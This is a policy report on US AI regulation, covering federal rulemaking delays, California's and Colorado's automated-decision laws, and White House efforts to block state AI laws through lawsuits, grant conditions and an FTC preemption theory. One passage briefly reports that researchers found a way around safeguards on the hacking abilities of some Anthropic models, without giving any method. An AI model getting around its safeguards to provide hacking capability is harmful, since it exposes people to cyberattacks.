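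The 30-day comment period was also a small part of the delay, since Commerce had taken more than ten months to produce the proposal. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order 101 days later, on his first day in office. On 23 January he told agencies to revise or rescind policies that stemmed from the order, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

The Defense Production Act remained in force, so Commerce still had the legal power to request the information, but it was no longer under a presidential order to do so. Commerce kept the answers to a compulsory one-off survey it had sent developers in January 2024, but the regular reports never began.

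Even if the rule had been finished in December 2024, the new Congress could have cancelled it, or the new administration could have declined to enforce it. The administration did the latter with another Biden rule, which Commerce issued in January 2025 to restrict exports of AI chips and the weights of some advanced models. Companies had to start complying with parts of that rule on 15 May. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Commerce had not yet issued the formal notice of rescission.

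### Who supplies the evidence?

Critics of comment periods worry that companies can dominate them by submitting more technical information than anyone else. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI, including proposed rules and general requests for information. After removing short comments, duplicates and supplementary files, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

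A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table compares other groups with businesses, adjusting for the length of the comment.

| Commenter | Citations compared with businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

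Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, which may mean companies leave the legal arguments to them. Self-citation was common in every type of organisation, but 38 commenters accounted for 55% of it, and only ten of them were businesses.

These results are evidence against the idea that companies swamp regulators with research, at least in public comments. They don't show that companies lack influence, because Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether regulators changed anything in response, and many of the proceedings had not led to a regulation. Counting citations also misses some useful unpublished evidence. For example, the Chamber based its objection to the 5,000-hour estimate on what its members told it.

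Another problem is that the study included only proceedings in which the agency later published some response, such as a report or guidance. A rule that an agency abandoned without publishing anything would tend to be left out, so the study can't show how often comments help to stop a rule.

Research on other federal rules is mixed on how much comments influence agencies. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, in which the binding text didn't change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency referred to a comment. Love argues that agencies often discuss comments to protect themselves in court, so a long official reply is poor evidence that a commenter got its way.

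### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency finished its AI-related rules years late and in a narrower form. They cover businesses that use personal data and software to make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Voters approved the underlying law in November 2020, which set a deadline of 1 July 2022 for the rules. The agency was new and had to hire its first staff before it could write the rules.

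The California Privacy Protection Agency published a first draft of its rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act in November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act*, and began the formal process a year later. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes substantial revisions in spring 2025, followed by a unanimous board vote in July. The agency says California's Office of Administrative Law, which checks that agencies have followed the law, approved the rules on 22 September 2025.

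| Provision | Formal proposal, November 2024 | Final rules, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Tools that replace human decisions or substantially facilitate them | Tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions |
| Artificial intelligence | Named in the rules on automated decisions | References removed |
| Behavioural advertising | Included in the rules on automated decisions | Removed |

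Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants, and a manager relies heavily on the scores when choosing whom to interview. The proposal would have covered this software, but under the final rules the employer can avoid the duties if the manager understands the scores, considers other relevant information and has the authority to overrule the software. The duties still apply if the manager just approves whatever the software recommends.

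That condition makes the narrower definition easier to defend, because it gives employers a reason to keep a competent person involved. But the definition removes protection from applicants whose scores strongly influence a decision without determining it.

The California Privacy Protection Agency held several hearings and reviewed hundreds of comments, according to its *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Governor Newsom also gave feedback, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations After Over a Year* (2025). This makes it hard to attribute any particular cut to the draft rules to industry comments alone.

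The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using automated decisions have until 2027 to comply with the rules on those decisions. They must start sending the agency information about their risk assessments in April 2028, and Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations* gives dates between 2028 and 2030 for the cybersecurity audits. The first filings will arrive almost six years after the original deadline for writing the rules.

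### Judges who no longer defer

For forty years, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this principle, known as *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still consider the agency's view, and Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency.

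The major questions doctrine is another obstacle to ambitious rules. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plant emissions, the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political significance, so it can't rely on vague wording in an old statute to take control of a major new field.

The Commerce reporting rule would have had a reasonable chance of passing both tests. The Defense Production Act expressly allows the president to require reports, and a reporting duty for at most 15 companies is modest. Opponents could still have argued that permanent quarterly reports on safety go beyond a study of the country's industrial capacity. Before *Loper Bright*, Commerce would have needed only a reasonable reading of the statute, but now it would have to persuade the judge that its reading was the best one.

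A requirement to get government approval before releasing a model would be much riskier. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law first, and warns that even then ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Writing detailed requirements into the statute reduces the legal risk but makes them harder to update. If Congress leaves the details to an agency, it needs to say so clearly.

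These limits also apply to federal agencies that want less regulation, including those Trump has asked to act against state AI laws. They don't apply to a state agency carrying out its own state's law.

### Acting by letter

Some legal scholars call it "ossification" when rulemaking becomes so slow and risky that agencies avoid it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that agencies then turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less open to public scrutiny. He concludes that lawmakers should mostly rely on general laws, such as those on fraud and liability, instead of writing special rules for new technology. One could accept his diagnosis but argue for simpler rulemaking instead.

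In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed how quickly an agency can act without writing a rule. On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). Ten days later, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The letter relied on export-control law, which largely exempts Commerce from the usual rulemaking procedure.

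Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. On 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter exempting those employees and certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). A comment period would have let Anthropic raise both problems before the restriction took effect, but it would also have left the models available for weeks despite the security concern.

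## Can the White House block state AI laws without Congress?

No statute gives the president a power over state AI laws similar to the export-control powers that Congress created and the Commerce Department used to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. Donald Trump has tried to stop state AI laws anyway since 11 December 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365. Days earlier, that year's second attempt to get preemption through Congress had failed. A year after the order, it had not led any court to block a state AI law, but some state legislators had dropped bills after hearing that the White House opposed them.

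### What an executive order can do

An executive order can override state law only if the president draws on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives him. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills by executive order because he had no such power.

Agencies can sometimes preempt state law with their own rules, but only within the authority Congress has given them. The Supreme Court said so in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), when it refused to let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) override state rules on how telephone companies depreciated their equipment. Congress itself preempted state law when it barred states from regulating airline prices and restricted their power to regulate emissions from new cars, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes.

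Some who want a national standard accept that preempting state laws ultimately requires Congress. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for online businesses, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that non-binding guidance can't replace preemption by statute. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said Congress is "where preemption authority ultimately lies", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

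Trump therefore asked his advisers to draft a law, which led to the March 2026 framework. In the meantime, he gave four agencies five tasks. The table compares the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), with what the agencies had done a year later.

| Task | Deadline | Authority claimed | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | The attorney general's power to sue, on constitutional or other grounds | Running since January; no court ruling |
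| Commerce Department: list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | The statute on the duties of its telecommunications agency | Apparently unpublished |
| Commerce Department: notice withholding broadband money | 11 March 2026 | The statute behind the broadband grants | No notice on AI laws |
| FTC: policy statement on preemption | 11 March 2026 | The ban on deceptive practices in the FTC Act | Proposed on 1 July; not final |
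| FCC: proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | None cited | Deadline not yet running |

### The task force can only ask a judge

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force in an internal memo on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. Its members come from the department's senior offices and its Civil Division, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. It can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.

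Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW that without Congress the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for them (*Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*). His claim is stronger for punishment than for lawsuits, because the Justice Department has often sued states over laws that conflict with federal ones and doesn't need a new statute to do so.

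The Justice Department still needs a good legal argument. The Supreme Court's pork ruling makes the interstate commerce claim difficult, and there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. The Associated Press reported in June that the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The department had joined the legal fight against Colorado's 2024 AI law, but the state replaced that law before any court ruled. The department doesn't appear to have sued over the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois.

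In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement, according to Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### The missing list

Two of the other tasks depend on Commerce's list. Only states with laws on the list would lose broadband money, and the FCC's deadline starts to run only when Commerce publishes the list. In May, the National Law Review described Commerce's evaluation as stalled. The administration therefore has the same problem as supporters of many AI rules, because a delay at one step holds up the later ones.

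Trump told Commerce to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The frontier laws mostly require disclosures and reports, so they are more likely to meet the second criterion. Brooke Donilon, chief of staff at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the broadband programme, said in March that the funding restriction would target only "a handful of states". She described the target as a law that "directly impacts the development and success of AI", Broadband Breakfast reported (*Roth*, 2026). A law regulating frontier developers fits that description better than a ban on deepfakes, but she didn't name any laws.

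The FCC proceeding could matter most to frontier developers, because a federal standard for reporting and disclosure would overlap with much of what the state laws cover. But the FCC's main powers concern communication by wire and radio, and it would have to persuade a judge that they extend to disclosures about AI models. Since *Loper Bright*, the judge would not have to defer to the FCC's interpretation of the law. Broadband Breakfast reported in June that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had objected to FCC efforts to preempt state AI laws.

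### Broadband money as leverage

Congress created the $42.45 billion broadband programme, BEAD, in 2021. The administration cut its construction costs, leaving about $21 billion that states had hoped to spend on purposes such as training and helping people get online. Trump told Commerce to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for these "non-deployment funds", but only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

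In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But it said that a condition on federal money must be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and can't require a state to violate the Constitution. Congress also can't coerce the states, which the Court found it had done in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) by threatening to take all Medicaid funding from states that refused to expand the programme.

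Those cases limit Congress. Agencies are limited further because they can attach to grants only the conditions that Congress has authorised. An order from Trump's first term threatened to cut grants to cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. The Ninth Circuit ruled against it in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018) because Congress had not authorised that condition.

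States could make the same argument about BEAD. They could also argue that AI safety has little to do with laying cable. Trump seems to have anticipated this, since he told Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten BEAD projects. Coercion would be harder to prove, because BEAD is a one-off grant and much smaller than Medicaid.

In March, senior House Democrats, including Frank Pallone, called the condition "blatantly unlawful" and an impoundment, meaning a refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. No court has ruled on either claim, and states have no final condition to challenge yet.

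Commerce has repeatedly put off its guidance. NTIA announced on 6 March that it would miss the deadline, and in April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected a plan within two months. The notice NTIA issued on 3 September covered only a new round of construction grants and left other uses of the money and the AI condition to later guidance (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). At the end of September, six senators, including Republicans, Democrats and an independent, asked for that guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

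NTIA has said it will issue more guidance once it has a clearer estimate of the construction round's cost (Broadband Breakfast, *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round*, 2026). The round began in November and should take about nine months (Neenan, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, 2026), so states may not learn until well into 2027 which AI laws would cost them money.

A different BEAD condition shows how an agency could restrict state law by contract. In August, NTIA formally offered California $1.42 billion for construction. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that, to accept, the state would have to agree that for 14 years it would not enforce its broadband laws on affordability, reliability and net neutrality against providers that receive the money. Trump's AI order asks all agencies to consider similar agreements for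 their discretionary grants, with states promising not to enforce certain AI laws during the grant period. A state that signed would give up enforcement without any court having to find its law preempted, though it could still challenge the condition.

### The FTC's theory

On 1 July 2026, sixteen weeks after its deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. A policy statement explains how an agency intends to use its powers but doesn't bind courts or states.

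The FTC argues that AI companies lead consumers to expect the most accurate answers their systems can give. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal, such as an ideological one, could therefore be deceiving consumers in violation of the FTC Act. If a state law requires a company to do this, the company can't obey both laws. The FTC says the state law is then "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

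Courts do recognise this kind of preemption, but whether there is any such conflict here is another matter.

Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia disputed the premise about consumers in a joint comment (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026). They argued that a model's answers are never simply neutral, because developers choose the training data, adjust the model afterwards and block some accurate answers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. They also said that consumers expect products to comply with the law. On preemption, they argued that only Congress or a court can declare a state law preempted, and noted that the FTC concedes the Act contains no express preemption.

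*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) makes a related objection, arguing that obeying a state consumer-protection law isn't deceptive and that the FTC was discouraging compliance by threatening companies with enforcement. NetChoice seems to have seen some risk of this too, because it asked the FTC to protect companies that follow state law in good faith.

Another weakness of the theory is that a company could often obey both laws by telling users how and why it had adjusted its system, since the FTC objects to undisclosed goals. A judge would then have little reason to find a conflict unless the state also forbade the disclosure. Moriarty (2026) goes further in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* and finds no meaningful argument for implied preemption in the statement.

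The FTC's example was Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed and replaced seven weeks earlier. The theory would fit the frontier laws even less well, because a developer can publish safety plans, report incidents and hire auditors without changing a model's answers. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

### The case for one national standard

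Trump's order gives several reasons for overriding the states. It says that fifty sets of rules are harder to follow than one, especially for start-ups, and that some states try to regulate conduct beyond their borders. It also says that state laws can force ideological bias into models and that heavy regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over foreign rivals. At a Senate hearing in April, Lutnick argued for shared "best practices" instead of a patchwork (Broadband Breakfast, *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance*, 2026).

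The cost argument has some force, because a small company may need almost as much legal advice as a large one to check the rules in every state. But the three frontier laws are largely alike and put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The argument is stronger for laws on AI in hiring or lending, which can affect small companies and differ more from state to state. In both cases, it supports Congress passing a national standard. Blocking state laws without one would reduce the number of rules developers face without making them uniform.

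The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not appear to have changed the administration's position on state laws. AI companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. A voluntary accord can't preempt a state law, and Trump has not revoked the 2025 order. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to check that any voluntary commitments were consistent with their duties under state law. The accord may make it harder for the administration to call Illinois's audit requirement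 onerous, but the administration could also argue that companies now hire auditors voluntarily.

### Have states backed down?

The clearest evidence of an effect comes from Louisiana, where legislators said they had withdrawn or stopped work on four bills after the office of Governor Jeff Landry, a Republican, told them the White House opposed the bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) recounts this but doesn't establish whether the legislators were more worried about money or about opposing a president of their own party.

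In Missouri, a bill by state Senator Joe Nicola, a Republican, would ensure that a person or company was always liable for harm caused by AI. The state planned to spend $800 million of its $1.7 billion BEAD allocation on construction, and legislators feared losing the other $900 million if they passed the bill. Nicola planned to ask the White House for feedback to ease their concerns. The threat clearly made his colleagues hesitate, but that doesn't prove it blocked the bill.

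California legislators dropped a bill to cap broadband prices for poorer households after NTIA warned that the state could lose BEAD funding. The bill wasn't about AI, but the decision to drop it shows that the prospect of losing this money can influence a state that often opposes Trump.

Other suspected effects are conjecture. Governor Hochul agreed to weaken New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order, but she publicly said the changes were needed to match California's law and make the duties more specific. Colorado replaced its law while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it, but Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the law when he signed it in 2024. In April 2026, California and Illinois were the last two states waiting for NTIA to approve their BEAD construction plans. Both have been active on AI, but there is no evidence this caused the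 wait, and NTIA later approved both plans.

State legislatures as a whole kept pursuing AI legislation. EPIC counted over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and around 1,400 in roughly the first half of 2026. Illinois legislators passed their frontier bill almost unanimously, with an audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, described the state to the Associated Press as "pretty independent."

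Counting bills can't settle the question, because a legislator who decides not to propose a bill usually leaves no record, and one who narrows a bill may not say why. The Associated Press found that legislators were proposing more targeted bills than before, but linked this to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader ones.

Uncertainty about what counts as "onerous" may itself discourage legislation. At the April hearing, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Lutnick whether the standard was basically that states shouldn't legislate on AI at all. If Commerce named a handful of laws, most other states would know theirs were safe, but until then cautious legislators have to guess. But the threat may weaken the longer Commerce goes without carrying it out.

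The November elections reduced the White House's influence in the states. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general's offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Few of the new officials are likely to relay White House objections as Landry's office did, and the new attorneys general could join lawsuits over withheld money.

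States can also act against developers without passing AI laws. On 14 October, attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* explains that the suits rely on general laws against unfair and deceptive practices. Trump's order targets state AI laws, so states could probably still bring cases like these even if every part of the order succeeded.

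## Why was Colorado's 2024 AI law replaced before it took effect?

Colorado enacted SB 24-205 in May 2024, postponed it once, and replaced it with a narrower law two years later, before it took effect. Business groups, the governor, xAI and the Trump administration tried to change or stop it. The dispute moved from the governor's office to the legislature, two advisory groups and a federal court, and then to the attorney general's rulemaking for the replacement.

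SB 24-205 dealt with discrimination in "consequential decisions", such as whether a person gets a job, a loan or a home. It was not a frontier law, because it did not address catastrophic risk. But it required developers of high-risk AI systems, as well as deployers (the businesses that use them), to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination".

### Signed with reservations

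Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024, although the Consumer Technology Association and others had urged him to reject it. He signed "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and asked for improvements before the law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In a joint letter a week later, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), business groups thanked him for his concerns and complained that legislators had not addressed most of the groups' own.

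On 13 June, almost 22 months before xAI sued, Polis promised to revise the law. He was joined by its main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, and by Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced it. Their open letter, published by the State of Colorado (2024), proposed a narrower definition of AI and less regulation of small companies that use other firms' software. They also wanted to replace mandatory advance disclosures with investigations by the attorney general after problems occurred, and they were open to a delay.

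Governor Hochul had agreed her main changes to New York's RAISE Act before she signed it, but Polis had only a promise of talks.

### Two years of failed rewrites

A 26-member task force spent the second half of 2024 seeking a compromise, but its final report listed more disagreements than agreements. Rodriguez introduced a rewrite anyway on 28 April 2025, about ten days before the session ended. Technology companies and venture capitalists criticised it immediately, and the bill failed on the last day of the session, according to Colorado Politics' *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025).

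Polis put the issue on the agenda of a six-day special session in August. This time the talks broke down over joint and several liability, which can let an injured person recover all the damages from either the developer or the deployer, regardless of each one's share of the blame. Rodriguez removed everything from his bill except a new start date of 30 June 2026. He told senators it had become "impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone" (Colorado Politics, *Advocates say delay of Colorado AI regulations offers breathing room*, 2025).

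In the next round of bargaining, businesses had a strong reason to compromise only if they expected the 2024 law to take effect without a deal. Because legislators had already postponed it, businesses could hope for another postponement.

In October, Polis appointed a second working group with 19 voting members. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended creating it, according to Route Fifty's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026). The group met in private, often with business and technology representatives on one side and civil rights and labour groups on the other.

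On 17 March 2026, Polis announced that the group had agreed unanimously on a replacement. The replacement resolved the liability dispute by making developers and deployers each liable for their share of the fault. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that consumers would get notices, explanations and a chance to correct their data, but companies would have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Companies would also have 90 days to correct a violation before facing a fine.

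### What the judge ordered

xAI sued Weiser on 9 April, 23 days after that announcement. It brought six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. One of its targets was an exemption for AI uses meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that this wrote discrimination into the law.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that the law would push companies to adjust their systems by race and sex whenever results differed between groups, even if no court had found anything unlawful. This was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's December 2025 order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

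The Justice Department's right to join came from Congress, however. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States intervene in an equal protection case if the US attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The department would have no automatic right to join a case based only on free speech, such as a challenge to a frontier law's disclosure rules, but it could file its own suit or ask a judge for permission to join.

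Weiser didn't oppose the intervention. On the same day, he, xAI and the department asked the court to put the case on hold, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* gives the full text of his order:

- Weiser may not start enforcement, or even an investigation, over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future request for a preliminary injunction.
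- This applies to SB 24-205 and to any replacement enacted in the same legislative session.
- xAI must make its request within 28 days after the "final adoption" of rules under either law.

Mondaq (2026) describes this as an order "blocking the state from enforcing SB 205", although the article later explains that the parties had agreed to it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls it a temporary restraining order. The order does prevent enforcement, but Chung granted it because it was unopposed and would save the parties and the court work. He didn't decide whether the law was constitutional or whether xAI was likely to win.

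Weiser gave up little at first by agreeing to the pause. He did not plan to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the law until the rules were finished, according to the joint motion quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). The pause also spared his office from defending a law that legislators were about to replace.

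But he agreed to more than his own timetable required. The pause continues after the rules are finished, and it also protects companies from later penalties. If a company breaks the new law in January and the court rules in March, the state can't penalise the January violation unless the court changes the order.

The state agreed to an order that protects every company the law covers, not only xAI. If xAI had won an injunction after a contested hearing, *Trump v. CASA* would probably have limited it to xAI.

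### How the two laws differ

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, four days after the order. The House passed it on 9 May by 57 votes to 6, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The table compares the old law with the signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
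|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty; existing anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Checks in advance | Impact assessments and risk management policies | None |
| What developers tell deployers | Includes how they evaluated the system and reduced the risk of discrimination | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits and instructions for use |
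| Disclosures to the attorney general | Required | Not routinely required, but companies must keep records for three years |
| After a decision against someone | Main reasons, the AI's contribution and the data sources; correction and appeal | The software's role within 30 days, with more on request; correction, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Any system that interacts with consumers | Only software that materially influences a consequential decision |
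| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A separate chatbot law passed in the same session restores part of what the replacement dropped. It requires operators of conversational AI services to tell users they are not talking to a human, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

SB 26-189 leaves out many general chatbots. It doesn't cover a chatbot that nobody has marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions, as long as its usage policy forbids using its output for them. A frontier developer can therefore keep an ordinary chatbot outside the law partly by including that ban in its usage policy. The law would still cover a version sold for screening job applicants.

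### What did the lawsuit add?

The lawsuit can't explain most of the law's weakening, because the working group had already agreed to it. The group's March proposal removed the audit requirements and relied on notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026). PYMNTS (2026) reports that Rodriguez said the later bill matched the proposal by "98%". In one of the few visible changes, the final law cut the time businesses had to correct a violation from 90 days to 60. If the lawsuit had frightened legislators into further concessions, that period would more likely have stayed the same or grown.

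The suit may still have helped the bill pass. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors said repealing the old law would make the case moot. That gave legislators who disliked the compromise another reason to vote for it. But the bill could have passed quickly without the suit, because the groups whose disagreements had blocked the earlier bills had unanimously agreed to a deal, and the old law was due to take effect in eight weeks.

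Federal pressure may also have influenced the rewrite before xAI sued. Trump criticised Colorado's law in an executive order in December 2025, about two months into the working group's talks. Rodriguez later described the new bill as a response to an administration that had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI", according to News From The States (2026). The group met in private, so it is hard to tell whether federal pressure led its consumer advocates to accept less. State leaders had already been promising a rewrite for 18 months when Trump issued the order, so some weakening was likely anyway.

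The litigation's clearest effect is to delay enforcement. The attorney general could otherwise start enforcing the new law on 1 January 2027, but under the April order he must wait for a ruling on a request that xAI had not yet made by mid-November.

### A retreat or a better law?

Rodriguez told the *Colorado Sun* that "everybody lost and everybody won" and that the state still had consumer protections, though fewer than he would have liked (Axios, *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor*, 2026).

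EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out that the new act repeals significant parts of the old one and delays the rest. Others think Colorado improved its law. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state shifted its focus from the technology to its effects on people. Loren Furman, who heads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and served on the working group, praised the new act for how it divides liability and for not creating a new right for individuals to sue.

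On preventing discrimination, the new law is more accurately described as a retreat. Suppose hiring software rejects 60% of women and 40% of equally qualified men. Under the new law, each rejected woman can learn that software influenced the decision, correct mistakes in her data and perhaps have a person review the result. But she wouldn't learn from her notice that men did better. An impact assessment might have revealed the gap before the employer used the software.

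The new law has advantages for people who have already suffered discrimination and for small deployers. It states that both developers and deployers can be liable under existing anti-discrimination laws. It also generally voids contract terms that make one pay for the other's discrimination, so a large developer can't use its bargaining power to pass that cost to a small deployer. Supporters can argue that the old law's stronger duties were worth little if legislators were going to keep postponing them.

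### Is enforcement still suspended?

Weiser's office proposed rules for the new law in August and revised them on 6 October, after receiving more than sixty comments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). At a hearing on 26 October, much of the debate was about when software "materially influences" a decision. For example, a bank's software might recommend refusing a loan, and an employee who reviews the application independently might also refuse it. Some speakers wanted the law to apply only if the employee had relied on the software. Others supported the draft, which presumed that certain kinds of output are influential, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

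Business groups also asked for more time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) requested at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this promise wouldn't bind anyone later, which is a reasonable concern because Weiser leaves office in January. However, the court order already gives companies a binding pause of unknown length.

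The office adopted the rules on 19 November and kept the January start date. A company that refuses human review as commercially unreasonable will need specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the rules become final 20 days after publication, and publication had to wait for a formal opinion from the attorney general.

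Enforcement was therefore still suspended in early December. xAI has until 17 December to request an injunction if 19 November counts as the "final adoption", and longer if the phrase means the day the rules become final. In its California case, xAI got a ruling about nine weeks after it sued. If it waited a similar time from 17 December, the state could penalise violations from early March 2027.

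xAI might also decide not to continue. The new law drops the discrimination duty at the centre of its complaint, which makes many of its claims moot, according to the National Law Review (2026). But the order doesn't say what happens if xAI misses its deadline. Read literally, the pause would then have no end, because it lasts until the court rules on a request that xAI never made. The state would probably have to ask the court to lift it.

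Companies must still comply from 1 January, but only the attorney general can enforce the new notice and review duties. For the 2026–27 budget year, legislators gave his department $46,190 to carry out the act, assuming it would need less than half of one extra full-time position.

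## How was the EU AI Act delayed after it had been adopted?

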